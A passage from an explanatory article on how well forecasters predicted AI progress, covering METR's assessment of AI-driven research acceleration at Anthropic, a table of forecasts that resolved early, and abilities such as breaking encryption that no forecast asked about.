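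It is harder to explain why progress sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. If they were right, progress should perhaps have more than doubled, unless something else was holding it back. But METR based these figures on informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

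Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The forecasting record here is also poor. The acceleration surprised METR's own team, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to Mowshowitz.

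### Errors of timing, size and kind

One-year forecasts that missed by a large amount were often only a few months late, while longer forecasts were off by years. If Cybench scores rose evenly during 2025, they passed the predicted 62% after about seven months. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion, it passed the predicted $16 billion at about the same time.

| Forecast | Expected date | How early it happened |
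|---|---|---|
| 62% on Cybench | End of 2025 | About 5 months |
| Revenue rate of $16 billion | End of 2025 | About 5 months |
| ECI score of 169 | End of 2026 | At least 7 weeks |
| 33% on hard coding problems (LEAP experts) | End of 2030 | About 5 years |
| Olympiad gold (superforecasters) | About 2035 | About 10 years |

Not every forecast was too cautious, as SWE-bench Verified shows. One-year forecasts are also not always this accurate. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH in June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. In recent years, when people had a clear trend to extend, year-ahead forecasts of scores on named tests have been tolerably accurate. They may become poor again if the pace of progress changes.

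Predicting an ability five months late is a serious error for a developer that releases a new model every few months, because the ability could arrive one or two models earlier than the developer had prepared for. It could reduce this risk by preparing for the top of a forecast's range as well as the most likely value. The range from Epoch's trend would have included Fable 5.2, though barely.

A wider range does not help with abilities that nobody asked about. In early December 2026, three US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, warns that AI will gain abilities in ways people were not considering in advance. The 2025 survey had questions about cybersecurity contests and OpenAI's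 risk ratings, and Cotra listed ten tasks for 2026, but none of these questions or tasks concerned breaking the encryption that the internet relies on. Forecasters might have answered such a question well, but we can't judge that from their record, which covers only the questions that someone thought to ask.
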